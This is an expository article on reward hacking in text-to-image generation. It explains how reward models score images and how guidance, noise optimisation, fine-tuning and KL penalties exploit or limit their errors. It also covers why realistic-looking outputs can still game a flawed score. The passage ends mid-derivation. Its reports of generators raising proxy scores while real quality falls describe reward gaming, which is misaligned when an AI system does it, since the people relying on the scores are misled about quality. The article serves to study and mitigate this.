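# Reward hacking in image generation that realism constraints do not prevent

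## How a reward model steers a diffusion model

A text-to-image generator turns a written prompt into a picture. Developers steer or train such generators with a reward model, a learned network that takes an image, usually together with its prompt, and returns a score that estimates human judgment. The estimate can be wrong, so a picture can score higher than people would rate it.

In *A deep architecture for unified aesthetic prediction*, Murray and Gordo (2017) trained a network to predict the ratings, from 1 to 10, that members of a photography website gave each other's pictures. They then held the network fixed and adjusted the pixels of test photographs to raise the predicted ratings. On most photographs, they could increase the predicted rating by up to one point, or even more, with changes invisible to the eye.

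In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro to score well on HPS, a reward model trained on people's choices between images. Janus-Pro is not a diffusion model, but a reward acts on it in much the same way. Its score rose, but its images matched their prompts less well and had vibrant backgrounds and striking, often over-saturated colours. The same training also produced unrealistic errors, such as warped tennis rackets and duplicated limbs. But real photographs and posters can have loud colours too, so a rule that keeps pictures realistic can exclude invisible noise and still allow these colours.

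### From noise to picture

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (Jiao, Chen and Li, 2025) describes the standard construction. A forward process adds random noise to a training image in many small steps until only noise remains, and a network learns to reverse the steps. To make a new image, the sampler starts from fresh noise and runs the learned reversal.

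Flow models do the same along a straight line, which makes the algebra short. In the notation of Jeon and Kim (2026), in *RadAG*, a partly noised image is

$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon ,$$

where $z_0$ is the clean image, $\epsilon$ is noise, and $t$ runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). In practice $z_0$ is a compressed version of the image, a latent, and a decoder $D$ turns it into pixels. The network $v_\theta(z_t,t,c)$, with $c$ for the prompt, learns to predict $\epsilon - z_0$, the direction from image to noise. Sampling walks the other way, from $t$ to a smaller $t'$, by $z_{t'} = z_t + (t'-t)\,v_\theta$.

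Since the network predicts the whole direction, one can also jump straight to the end from any point on the way:

$$\hat z_{0|t} = z_t - t\,v_\theta(z_t,t,c).$$

This is the predicted clean image. If the network predicted the direction exactly, the formula would return $z_0$. But many clean images could lie under the same noise, so the formula returns something close to an average of them. This average is blurry early in sampling and sharpens as $t$ falls. Diffusion models have an equivalent called Tweedie's formula. Reward models need this estimate because they were trained on finished images, and their scores for half-noised ones mean little.

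### How the reward models learn

The oldest component still in wide use is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has an image encoder and a text encoder. OpenAI trained them on captioned images from the web to place matching images and captions close together in a shared vector space and mismatched pairs far apart. The similarity between an image and a prompt in that space then serves as a score, called CLIPScore, for how well the image fits the prompt. CLIPScore was not designed to measure taste, as *ReNO* (2024) points out.

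In 2022 Christoph Schuhmann, the founder of the non-profit LAION, put a small network on top of CLIP's image encoding and trained it to predict ratings from 1 to 10. This LAION aesthetic predictor does not use the prompt. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced where the ratings came from. About 60% of the images were photographs from the same competition site that Murray and Gordo used, with about 210 ratings each. Another 34% were AI-generated pictures with 1.2 ratings each on average, and the fifty most active volunteers supplied 87% of those ratings. The rest were logos rated by 18 people. Schuhmann chose the design and the mix of data largely by looking at the results. The competition ratings measured how well a photograph did in a contest on a set theme, while the others measured how much someone liked a picture outright. Schuhmann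 trained the predictor on both as if they were the same quantity.

Most later reward models learn from choices instead of ratings. People see two images for one prompt and pick the better one. For PickScore, visitors to a web application wrote their own prompts and could also declare a tie, according to *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026). The amount of such data has grown quickly. The table's counts for models up to 2025 come from Taylor and colleagues and from *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025). The last row describes a model from *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026). Most of that team works at Arena, a company that runs a public leaderboard where users vote between anonymous models.

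| Reward model | Year | Network underneath | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 2021 | CLIP | captions only, no judgments of quality |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 2022 | CLIP and a small network | ratings of about 429,000 images |
| ImageReward | 2023 | BLIP, another image-text encoder | 137,000 comparisons |
| PickScore | 2023 | CLIP | 584,000 comparisons |
| HPSv2 | 2023 | CLIP | 798,000 comparisons |
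| HPSv3 | 2025 | a vision-language model of the Qwen family | 1.17 million comparisons |
| Arena reward model | 2026 | Qwen3.6-27B | about 5 million votes |

The usual way to turn choices into a score is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Write $r(x,c)$ for the score of image $x$ under prompt $c$, $x_w$ for the image that won and $x_l$ for the one that lost. Then

$$P(x_w \succ x_l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(x_w,c) - r(x_l,c)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}} .$$

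Equal scores mean even odds, a lead of 1 means the higher-scoring image wins about 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of $-\log P$ over them. To account for unreliable votes, HPSv3 predicts a mean and a spread for each image's score and averages the formula over the resulting distributions. Ma and colleagues report that average agreement among annotators was 59.9% for the HPSv2 data and 76.5% for their own.

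The formula uses only the difference between two images' scores. Adding the same amount to the score of every image for a given prompt would not change the loss, so a score of 1.2 has no meaning on its own. The votes also don't record why people preferred one image to the other. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, observe that the two images in a pair often differ in style, flaws and content together, so a network can predict the winner from looks alone and learn little about whether the picture matches the prompt. To test this, they fixed the image and varied the text, checking which of two descriptions the reward model scored higher. On a test of where objects stand relative to one another, CLIP, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 got between 48.9% and 52.0% right, about the 50% expected from guessing.

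A newer option is to score images with a general vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in words. Su and colleagues asked one "Is this a good image of:" followed by the prompt, and used the probability of the answer "Yes" as the score. Without any preference training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B predicted human choices in the ImageReward test set only 56.6% of the time, against 66.8% for HPSv3. On Winoground, a test with captions that rearrange the same elements, it scored 83.4% and HPSv3 scored 66.9%. Preference training seems to have made the model better at predicting human taste but worse at recognizing what is in the picture. Ban and colleagues therefore combine their preference model with a checklist method from *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026). A language model breaks each prompt into yes-or-no questions in advance, a vision-language model answers them for the generated image, and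 the score is the share of "yes" answers.

Older reward models are still in use. In 2026, Ban and colleagues trained directly against both PickScore and their own model, and Jeon and Kim used PickScore and an aesthetic reward on the current generator FLUX.2-klein. HPSv2, ImageReward and HPSv3 also remain common for training or evaluation. Newer reward models include *HPSv3++* (2026), *DiT-Reward* (2026), which bases its score on a generator's internal representations, and *RubricRM* (2026), which generates new grading criteria for each case.

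### Four ways to use a score

**Reward guidance** steers a frozen generator while it samples. At each step the method computes the predicted clean image, decodes it, scores it, and works out how to change the current noisy latent so that the score rises. Jeon and Kim write this as

$$g_t = \nabla_{z_t} R\big(D(\hat z_{0|t}),\,c\big), \qquad z_{t'} = z_t + (t'-t)\,v_\theta(z_t,t,c) + \lambda_t\, g_t .$$

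The first two terms of the update are the ordinary sampling step. The third pushes the latent toward a higher reward $R$, with strength $\lambda_t$; at $\lambda_t = 0$ the reward model has no effect. The method builds on classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol introduced in 2021 to push samples toward a chosen class such as "cat". It takes a lot of computation because the gradient must be backpropagated through the reward model, the decoder and the whole generator at every step. The formula itself also doesn't keep the latent near the paths that the generator learned, so a large $\lambda_t$ can move it into regions the network did not encounter in training.

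**Noise optimisation** changes the starting noise and leaves the sampling rule alone. The best-known early method is *ReNO* (2024). According to *Controlling Latent Diffusion Using Latent CLIP* (2025), ReNO generates an image, scores it with a weighted set of reward models, adjusts the noise along the gradient to raise the score, and repeats this about fifty times. An extra term in the objective discourages noise that the generator would handle badly. The unmodified generator still produces every image, but from optimised noise instead of random noise.

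**Best-of-N** needs no gradient. The generator makes $N$ images in the normal way and the reward model picks one:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x_1,\dots,x_N} r(x_i,c).$$

*ImageReward* (2023) compared reward models by having each select the best of 64 images for each prompt. People then compared these selections with ordinary output from Stable Diffusion 1.4. On real users' prompts, they preferred PickScore's selections 72% of the time and the ImageReward model's 73%. ImageReward's own scores averaged 1.34 for its selections and 0.70 for PickScore's, but most of that lead made no difference to the people comparing the images.

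**Fine-tuning** changes the generator's weights, so whatever the reward favours turns up in later pictures without further steering. Some methods send the reward's gradient back through the last sampling steps into the weights. Others use reinforcement learning, which needs only the scores of finished images. Su and colleagues give the common objective as

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,c)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot|c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|c)\big),$$

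where $p_\theta$ is the generator in training and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the original. KL divergence measures, in nats, how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Such a penalty is one example of a realism constraint, a rule that keeps generated images natural-looking.

Methods that don't use gradients can still produce adversarial noise. The search in *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) starts from a blank canvas, tries changes to single pixel values, and keeps each change that raises the CLIP similarity to a chosen target. The search needs only this score, and the canvas can end up nearly blank and still score as highly similar to the target. Best-of-N avoids this because it can only pick among pictures that the generator made, not because it lacks a gradient.

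### Reward hacking and the image manifold

Reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy makes results worse by the standard the proxy stands in for. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines it for image generation as a rise in scores while people judge the images to be of lower quality or find unwanted patterns in them. Goodhart's law is broader, stating that a measure tends to stop being a good one once it becomes a target. It also covers the milder case in which the score rises but quality stays the same. When Ban and colleagues optimised the generator FLUX.2-dev against PickScore or their own preference model alone, the score kept rising while actual quality levelled off and then fell.

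Separating invisible noise from loud colour requires the idea of an image manifold. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels in three colours is a list of 786,432 numbers. Filling in the list at random almost always produces static. The lists that look like photographs, paintings or drawings form a thin set within the space of all possible lists, called the image manifold. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) describes the manifold in terms of frequency: natural images carry most of their energy in broad shapes and gradual changes, whereas adversarial noise is typically fine-grained.

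**Off-manifold exploitation** raises the score with changes that take the image out of the natural-looking set. Murray and Gordo's altered photographs belong here even though they look normal, because a camera or a painter would not produce the added pattern. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, treat reward hacking in general as this kind of adversarial attack. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 and tracked how far the score dropped when they slightly altered each image in the direction that lowered it most. The larger the drop, the worse the images did on PickScore and ImageReward (correlations of −0.80 and −0.67). PickScore and ImageReward are also reward models, so this is indirect evidence about human preference, but it is consistent with scores that depend on tiny, fragile adjustments.

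**On-manifold exploitation**, or semantic Goodharting, raises the score with natural-looking content that the reward model overvalues. The higher score need not be sensitive to small pixel changes, so smoothing the score over such changes should leave much of the exploitation in place. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li et al., 2025) reports that HPSv2 favours reddish tones, PickScore favours purple images and ImageReward favours overexposed regions. These preferences cannot all be accurate copies of human taste. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) found that HPSv2 favours bright light and vivid colours, while PickScore favours dim light and muted colours. Both models started from the same size of CLIP, so their opposite preferences must come from the preference data or the training on it.

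When reward hacking raises a score, the rise does not reveal whether noise or some natural-looking feature caused it. In one example from *FASTER* (2026), a method for editing images, the request was for sunglasses. Optimising CLIPScore raised it from 0.223 to 0.356 without adding sunglasses, while an edit that did add them scored only 0.271. The comparison shows that CLIPScore favoured the wrong edit, but identifying the cause requires inspecting the image or knowing how it was made. A best-of-N winner is an unmodified sample, so it is as realistic as the generator's ordinary output. The same cannot be assumed of guided and fine-tuned images, whose realism needs separate evidence.

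## What realism constraints prevent and what they leave free

The raw gradient of a reward model is a poor guide to a better picture, and realism constraints exist to correct it. For each of the 786,432 numbers in a 512 by 512 image, the gradient gives the slope of the score as that number changes. For a small change $\delta$,

$$r(x+\delta) \approx r(x) + \nabla r(x)\cdot\delta .$$

Many tiny slopes can add up to a large change in the score. Suppose each number in the image runs from 0 to 1 and the slopes average 0.001 in size. If every number moves by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file records, in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by about 3 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 3-point lead corresponds to a 95% chance of winning, and nobody could see the change. The slope of 0.001 is made up, but adversarial attacks on image classifiers add up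 small effects in the same way.

Most such changes also lead away from natural images. A reward model learns from pictures that look natural, so its training constrains how the score differs between those pictures but barely constrains it in other directions, which are far more numerous. If the natural images around $x$ varied in 1,000 independent ways, a random direction would have on average about 0.13% of its squared length along them. A reward gradient is not random, since the network has learned something, but a step along it still tends to leave the manifold of natural images.

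### The two parts of a gradient

At a natural image $x$, some directions of change lead, at least for a small step, to other natural images. These directions form the tangent space. The directions at right angles to it, called normal, lead off the manifold. With $P$ for the projection onto the tangent space, the gradient splits into

$$\nabla r = \underbrace{P\,\nabla r}_{\text{tangential}} + \underbrace{(I-P)\,\nabla r}_{\text{normal}} .$$

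*GeoEdit* (2026) finds tangent directions by making many small random changes to the noise an image is generated from, running each version through the generator, and taking the main directions in which the results differ. These directions can include warmer light, another pose or a stronger colour, because a generator trained on varied pictures produces all of these variations.

Now write the reward as $r = r^* + e$, where $r^*$ is the score that people would give and $e$ is the model's error. After projection,

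$$P\,\nabla r = P\,\nabla r^* + P\,\nabla e .$$

Projection removes the normal part of the error gradient, and with it the adversarial noise, but leaves the tangential part, $P\,\nabla e$, unchanged. If a reward model overvalues strong colours, and natural images vary in colour strength, the push toward stronger colours lies in the tangent space, so projection does not remove it. Projection would remove the error's whole effect only if the error were the same for all neighbouring natural images.

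*Denoising as Projection* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves something close to this for a whole sampling run, although it does not discuss faulty rewards. Its method takes a gradient step on the noisy image and then applies the denoiser, which acts as an approximate projection onto the data. In the simplest case it studies, the data lie on a flat subspace and the objective has a single optimum. The part of the image outside the subspace then shrinks by a fixed factor at every step; at 5% per step, 0.6% of it remains after 100 steps. The part inside the subspace converges toward the objective's optimum there. With a reward model as the objective, the procedure would find the realistic image that the model scores highest, whether or not people would agree with the score. For curved manifolds, the paper proves only that the image approaches a point where the tangential gradient vanishes.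 The theory also assumes an exact denoiser.

### Guidance on the predicted clean image

The best-known method built on this idea is *Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion* (MPGD; He, Murata and colleagues, 2024). MPGD computes the reward gradient with respect to the predicted clean image, instead of the noisy latent used in ordinary reward guidance. It moves that prediction, and the sampler then adds back the right amount of noise. According to the comparison of guidance methods in *TAG* (2025), MPGD also projects the gradient onto the tangent space of the clean images, which it estimates with a pretrained autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them.

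The order of operations matters because a sampler is designed for a certain kind of input at each noise level. *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning* (2025), which builds on MPGD, explains the central theorem that if the change to the predicted clean image lies in the tangent space, the next noisy image concentrates near where noisy images of that level normally lie. A latent diffusion model already contains an autoencoder, so if the manifold is a flat subspace, a gradient taken in the latent space decodes to a tangent direction without further work. He, Murata and colleagues report that their shortcut makes sampling up to 3.8 times faster than the baselines with the same number of steps.

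MPGD checks the direction of each update, not the finished picture. It removes changes that the autoencoder cannot represent, including much fine-grained noise, but allows any change that the autoencoder can represent, such as a new subject, face or palette. The guarantee also depends on the quality of the autoencoder, because a decoder will turn any latent into a picture, even a latent unlike any it was trained on.

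Strict projection can also over-smooth images by keeping the sampler from exploring valid regions, according to *ManifoldGD* (2026). In *Manifold-Optimal Guidance* (2026), Jia, Luo and colleagues therefore shrink the normal part of the guidance to a tenth and keep the rest. They estimate the normal with a single direction, the one in which the model's probability rises fastest, although an image has a great many normal directions. Methods of this kind take little compute, but they filter out less than a full projection would.

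### Limits on the input noise

Noise optimisation can produce unrealistic images even though it leaves the generator unchanged, because the optimiser can find noise unlike any the generator was trained on. In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) adjusted the starting noise, and optionally the fresh noise that some samplers add at each step, to raise a reward. They found that the plain method sometimes produced high-scoring images outside the range of the original model, which they called out-of-distribution reward hacking.

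Their remedy penalises improbable noise, using classical results about random vectors with many entries. Stable Diffusion 1.5 starts from 16,384 independent Gaussian numbers for a 512 by 512 image. The length of such a vector is almost always close to 128, the square root of 16,384, and typically within 1 of it. A vector of zeros has a higher probability density than any other, but a random draw practically never comes near it, so a generator can't be expected to handle it well. A useful limit must therefore test whether the noise looks like a typical draw, not just whether its density is high.

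The test checks only the noise. It rejects noise vectors with the wrong length or visible patterns, and passes every image the generator makes from ordinary-looking noise, however rare that image is. Much of what passes is useful. *ReNO* raised scores on two tests of prompt-following by more than 20% in some cases, so the test clearly allows changes to objects and their arrangement. It also allows whatever the reward model scores too highly, and later experiments with ReNO found shifts in the people it depicts. Tang and colleagues prove that each step, if small enough, raises the average reward for any sufficiently smooth reward, even an inaccurate one.

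*MIRA* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that two noise vectors can be close together while the images they lead to are far apart in distribution. The paper reports that simple reward maximisation often gives oversaturated, high-contrast or unnatural images, and proposes to limit the distribution of images directly. That would address the mismatch between noise and images. But a search through ordinary-looking noise resembles best-of-N with an enormous N, and even if every noise vector were tested perfectly, the search could still select the ones whose images the reward model scores highest.

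### Robust classifiers and flattened rewards

Another approach is to change the classifier whose gradients steer the diffusion model. In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022), Kawar, Ganz and Elad trained this classifier to resist adversarial attacks. Adversarial training makes the small change to each training image that most increases the classifier's error, then trains the classifier on the altered image. A classifier trained this way cannot rely on faint patterns. Its gradients are "perceptually aligned", meaning that following them adds features a person would recognise as belonging to the class.

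Human raters markedly preferred images guided by a robustly trained classifier to images guided by an ordinary one, when both started from the same class and noise. The preferred images also did better on FID, which measures how closely the statistics of generated images match those of real ones. Robust training removes invisible changes, so visible changes make up more of the gradient, and any visible feature that the classifier overvalues can still be used to raise its score.

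Training a preference model in this way would take a larger network and more human labels, and Kim and Sim consider it impractical. Their method, RSA-FT, leaves the reward model as it is and replaces its score with the lowest score in a small neighbourhood:

$$\tilde r(x) = \min_{\|\epsilon\|<\rho} r(x+\epsilon) \;\approx\; r\!\left(x-\rho\,\frac{\nabla r(x)}{\|\nabla r(x)\|}\right) \;\approx\; r(x)-\rho\,\|\nabla r(x)\| .$$

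In the last form, an image loses points in proportion to how steep the score is around it, so an image on a narrow spike loses much of its score, while one on a broad plateau loses almost nothing. RSA-FT applies the same kind of penalty to steepness under small changes to the generator's weights.

Of the values tried, $\rho = 0.01$ worked best. Spread evenly over a 512 by 512 image, a change of that total length moves each number by about one hundred-thousandth, and a visible shift in colour is thousands of times larger. Flattening therefore tests whether a high score stays high after a microscopic change to the image, and a preference for reddish pictures would easily pass that test.

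The results fit this reading. Kim and Sim fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with AlignProp, a method that updates the model's weights using the reward gradient. On one set of prompts, AlignProp alone raised the HPSv2 score from 23.57 to 24.93, while the score from PickScore, a reward model not used in training, fell from 20.55 to 20.21. With flattening, HPSv2 reached 32.02 and PickScore 21.53. Seventeen people also preferred the flattened versions on larger generators, at rates of 57% to 65% for visual quality, although Kim and Sim call the study too small for firm conclusions. These comparisons would not reveal a bias toward a certain look if both reward models and the viewers shared it.

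### The KL penalty and its cost

A KL penalty limits the distribution of finished images instead of any single step. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, start from a known result about the penalised objective. Its exact optimum is a tilted distribution, the original model's distribution reweighted in favour of high-scoring images:

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}, \qquad \frac{p^*(x_1)}{p^*(x_2)} = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_1)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_2)}\;e^{(r(x_1)-r(x_2))/\beta},$$

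where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The penalty tests how probable an image was under the original model. An image that was impossible stays impossible, and a very improbable one needs a very high score to become common. If two images were equally probable, the first factor equals 1 and the reward model alone decides between them. When it ranks them wrongly, the penalty does nothing to correct the mistake.

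The penalty also holds back changes that people want. He, Ye and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium by reinforcement learning on two automatic scores. Optical character recognition (OCR) checks whether the requested words are legible in the image, and GenEval checks for the right objects, numbers, colours and positions. They did not use HPSv3 in training. Diversity measures how much images for the same prompt differ, and only their own method, GARDO, rewards these differences during training.

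| Training | Trained score | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | OCR 0.58, GenEval 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| OCR, no penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| OCR, KL penalty | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| OCR, GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| GenEval, KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GenEval, GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

The KL penalty preserved quality and variety, but the trained score was considerably lower after the same number of steps. Without a penalty, the usual version of the algorithm, which also rescales the rewards within each group of images, reached trained scores of 0.93 and 0.95, but its HPSv3 scores were even lower (8.11 and 6.73).

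GARDO tries to avoid the trade-off by penalising only the roughly 10% of images whose scores look least trustworthy. It treats an image as suspect if its rank in the batch is far higher under the trained score than its average rank under ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic predictor. GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current one from time to time, and gives extra reward to good images that differ from the others. The check for suspect images catches errors on which the scoring models disagree, but misses any weakness they all share. And because each replacement of the reference resets the starting point, the penalty no longer limits the total distance from the original generator.

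A KL penalty can discourage realistic images as well as unrealistic ones. He, Ye and colleagues trained models on prompts for one to nine objects and then asked for ten. The original model succeeded 1% of the time, compared with 9% after training with a strong KL penalty, 28% after training without one, and 38% after training with GARDO. A picture of ten objects can be realistic, but the penalty discourages it because the original model rarely produced one.

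### Possible, probable and realistic

"On the manifold" can mean different things. One meaning is that the image is possible, in that the model can produce it at all. A flow model with a smooth velocity network is reversible, so running the sampler backwards from any latent gives a noise vector that leads to it. Gaussian noise gives every vector a positive density, so every latent is possible in this sense, including those that decode to static.

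Requiring an image to be probable under the generator is stricter than requiring it to look realistic. Probability depends on the prompt and the training data, while people judge whether an image looks realistic. An image can meet either standard and fail the other. Generators produce malformed hands from ordinary noise, so a probable image can look unrealistic, and a correct picture of ten objects can be rare even if it looks realistic.

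The distinction matters for strong colours. Jia and colleagues blame drift off the manifold for the oversaturated images of classifier-free guidance. This technique exaggerates the difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt, and uses no reward model. *Probability-Conserving Flow Guidance* (Esmati, Hyung and colleagues, 2026) defines drift as departure from the model's own probability density, and its method weakens the part of the guidance that moves toward higher or lower density. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, raising the guidance strength from 7 to 15 increased measured saturation from 0.515 to 0.644, and the method reduced it to 0.581. On the generator Flux, the method brought saturation slightly below the level of normal guidance. Drift in this sense seems to explain part of the excess, although the method also reduces guidance late in sampling, which could account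 for some of the improvement.

If improbable colours count as off the manifold of realistic images, some oversaturation is an off-manifold failure. But improbable colours can still look natural, so limiting how improbable an image may be can reduce on-manifold reward hacking without ruling it out.

### Manifold drift as a root cause

Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, take the opposite emphasis and call drift away from the original model's manifold a root cause of reward hacking. They focus mainly on FlowDPO, which trains a flow model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected images. The training objective is to lower the model's prediction error on the preferred image relative to its error on the rejected one. Raising the error on the rejected image also serves this objective, and the model can do that by moving almost anywhere, including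 off the manifold.

The theorem concerns a single training step. Fix the input noise and let the weights move a small distance $\alpha$ along the training gradient. If the resulting change in the image has a component perpendicular to the manifold that is proportional to $\alpha$, the image leaves the manifold for every sufficiently small $\alpha$. This is because a short path along a smooth surface departs from its tangent plane only in proportion to the distance squared, so a departure proportional to the distance itself must leave the surface. The theorem applies to any training loss, but it gives only a sufficient condition. It does not establish how often real updates meet the condition, how far the images drift, or whether the drift raises the reward. It also assumes that the original model's images form a thin surface, which holds only approximately for a reversible flow.

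The remedy, ThermoDPO, adds an anchor to the loss:

$$\mathcal L = \mathbb E\left[t^2\,\tau\,\log\left(1 + e^{(\Delta^w-\Delta^l)/\tau} + e^{\ell^w/\tau}\right)\right].$$

Here $\ell^w$ is the squared prediction error on the preferred image, $\Delta^w$ and $\Delta^l$ are the changes in error on the preferred and rejected images since training began, and $\tau$ is a temperature that depends on the noise level $t$. The last exponential distinguishes this loss from a version of FlowDPO and keeps it from falling below $t^2\ell^w$, the squared distance between the preferred image and the model's one-step reconstruction of it. Since the preferred image lies on the data manifold, a low loss keeps the reconstruction near the manifold. At low temperatures, and under a mild condition, the method reduces to ordinary fine-tuning on preferred images. The experiments use a reweighted version with a stronger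 anchor near the end of sampling.

The anchor pulls the model toward every feature of the preferred images. If the people or the reward model that chose those images favoured loud colours, the anchor pulls the model toward loud colours too.

Han and colleagues first tested ThermoDPO on a curved surface in three dimensions, with two bumps where points count as preferred and a dip where they count as rejected. A generated point counts as on the surface if its height is within 0.15 of the surface's height at that location. At its most aggressive setting, FlowDPO put 92% of its points in the preferred regions but none on the surface. The summary score is the average of the share of points on the surface and the share that are both on the surface and preferred. FlowDPO scored 0.629 at its best setting, and ThermoDPO scored 0.899. Fine-tuning on preferred points alone scored 0.858, and 0.954 after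 ten times as many steps, so the anchor probably accounts for most of the improvement.

This is convincing evidence that drift can produce reward hacking, but it cannot show that stopping drift is enough to prevent it, because the labels contain no errors. A point on the surface is labelled preferred if it lies within 1 unit of the centre of a bump, and rejected if it lies within 1 unit of the centre of the dip. There is no learned reward model and no bad region with a good label, so the design excludes on-manifold exploitation. If one of the bumps were undesirable but still labelled preferred, ThermoDPO would move points there just as readily and score just as well.

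The experiment on real images used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. For each of 1,000 prompts, Han and colleagues generated 64 images, ranked them by the legibility of the requested text and kept one preferred and one rejected image. At the standard guidance strength of 4.5 the results were:

| Training | OCR | GenEval | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.63 | 8.68 |
| Preferred images only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 9.59 |
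| FlowDPO | 0.70 | 0.46 | 6.83 |
| FlowDPO with a KL-style penalty | 0.92 | 0.62 | 8.58 |
| ThermoDPO, reweighted | 0.87 | 0.65 | 9.46 |

FlowDPO made the text more legible and the pictures worse, while ThermoDPO improved both. Averaged over four scores, ThermoDPO gained 16.0% over the original model, against 13.8% for FlowDPO with the penalty and 13.1% for training on preferred images. At a guidance strength of 2, it gained 4.7%, less than the 6.9% from training on preferred images alone. FLUX.2-klein showed a similar pattern, with FlowDPO ahead on legibility and behind on the other scores. None of these scores measures distance from the manifold, and for the human comparison, one of the researchers judged images for 30 prompts.

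The choice of reward also matters, because a text reader scores only the words in a picture and so does not discourage a ruined background. Han and colleagues concede that drift is hard to notice with a reward such as PickScore, which scores the whole image, because the pictures still look good, but they suggest that it can still happen. However, if the score rises and the pictures look good but people do not like them any better, on-manifold exploitation explains the result at least as well as drift does. Drift is a real cause of reward hacking, but the evidence that it is the root cause comes from settings where on-manifold exploitation was absent or unlikely.

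### Three grades of evidence

Attributing a high score to on-manifold exploitation requires knowing that the image stayed realistic. The strongest grade of evidence is realism **by construction**, where the procedure can output only unaltered samples from the original generator. Best-of-N qualifies, although the generator's ordinary samples may include flaws such as malformed hands. Noise optimisation does not fully qualify, because it changes the generator's input, even though it leaves the generator itself intact.

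Evidence **by measurement** comes from a number that tracks realism, such as the length of the noise vector, the KL divergence from the original model or the distance from a known surface. The strength of this evidence depends on which number is used. FID describes a set of images, so it can miss a few bad ones. A second reward model may share the faults of the first, and its score can fall for reasons unrelated to realism.

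Evidence **by eye** means that people looked at the images and found them natural. It is stronger when it comes from independent viewers who do not know which method made which image than from researchers inspecting their own results. Visual inspection is the most direct test of whether a picture seems realistic. Viewers readily notice warped objects and blurred backgrounds, but they cannot rule out a pattern too faint to see, like the one that raised the predicted ratings of Murray and Gordo's photographs.

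## Why a reward model's errors survive among realistic images

Even if a realism constraint worked perfectly and a generator could produce only natural-looking images, the reward model would still rank some of them wrongly. The harm would depend on which image features the errors correlate with, how much the generator can vary those features, and how strongly the optimiser favours high-reward images.

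As before, write the score as true value plus error:

$$r(x) = r^*(x) + e(x).$$

A reward model's error matters here only if it differs between realistic images, and current reward models are inaccurate enough to allow many such differences. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* tested how often four reward models predicted human choices between images. CLIP was right 60.3% of the time, HPS 72.9%, and two stronger models, ICT and HP, 87.6% and 88.5%. Some of the misses may reflect disagreement among people. The paper hypothesizes that a weak reward model also gives credit for superficial features that happen to accompany good pictures, which a generator can then amplify.

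### The tilted distribution

The tilted distribution, the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective, is the easiest place to see what happens to the error. Let $p$ be the original model's distribution for a prompt and $\lambda = 1/\beta$ the strength of the optimisation, so that

$$p_\lambda(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p(x)\,e^{\lambda r(x)}, \qquad Z = \mathbb E_p\big[e^{\lambda r}\big].$$

To see why this is the optimum, take any other distribution $\rho$. Expanding the definition of KL divergence gives $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|p_\lambda) = \mathrm{KL}(\rho\|p) - \lambda\,\mathbb E_\rho[r] + \log Z$. Rearranged, this becomes

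$$\mathbb E_\rho[r] - \tfrac1\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|p) = \tfrac1\lambda\big(\log Z - \mathrm{KL}(\rho\|p_\lambda)\big).$$

The left side is the objective. On the right, $\log Z$ does not depend on $\rho$, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Therefore $\rho = p_\lambda$ maximizes the objective. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, reach the same result with a Lagrange multiplier.

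Because tilting only reweights the original model's images, it adds no new ones. Han and colleagues rely on this fact when they argue that drift off the manifold violates the objective from which preference training derives. But the tilt also contains the error:

$$p_\lambda(x) \;\propto\; p(x)\;e^{\lambda r^*(x)}\;e^{\lambda e(x)}.$$

The reward model's error gets the same exponential weight as the true value. If two realistic images are equally probable and equally good, but the reward model overrates one of them by a point, that image becomes 2.7 times as common as the other at $\lambda = 1$ and 55 times as common at $\lambda = 4$.

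Differentiating the averages with respect to $\lambda$ shows how fast each part grows:

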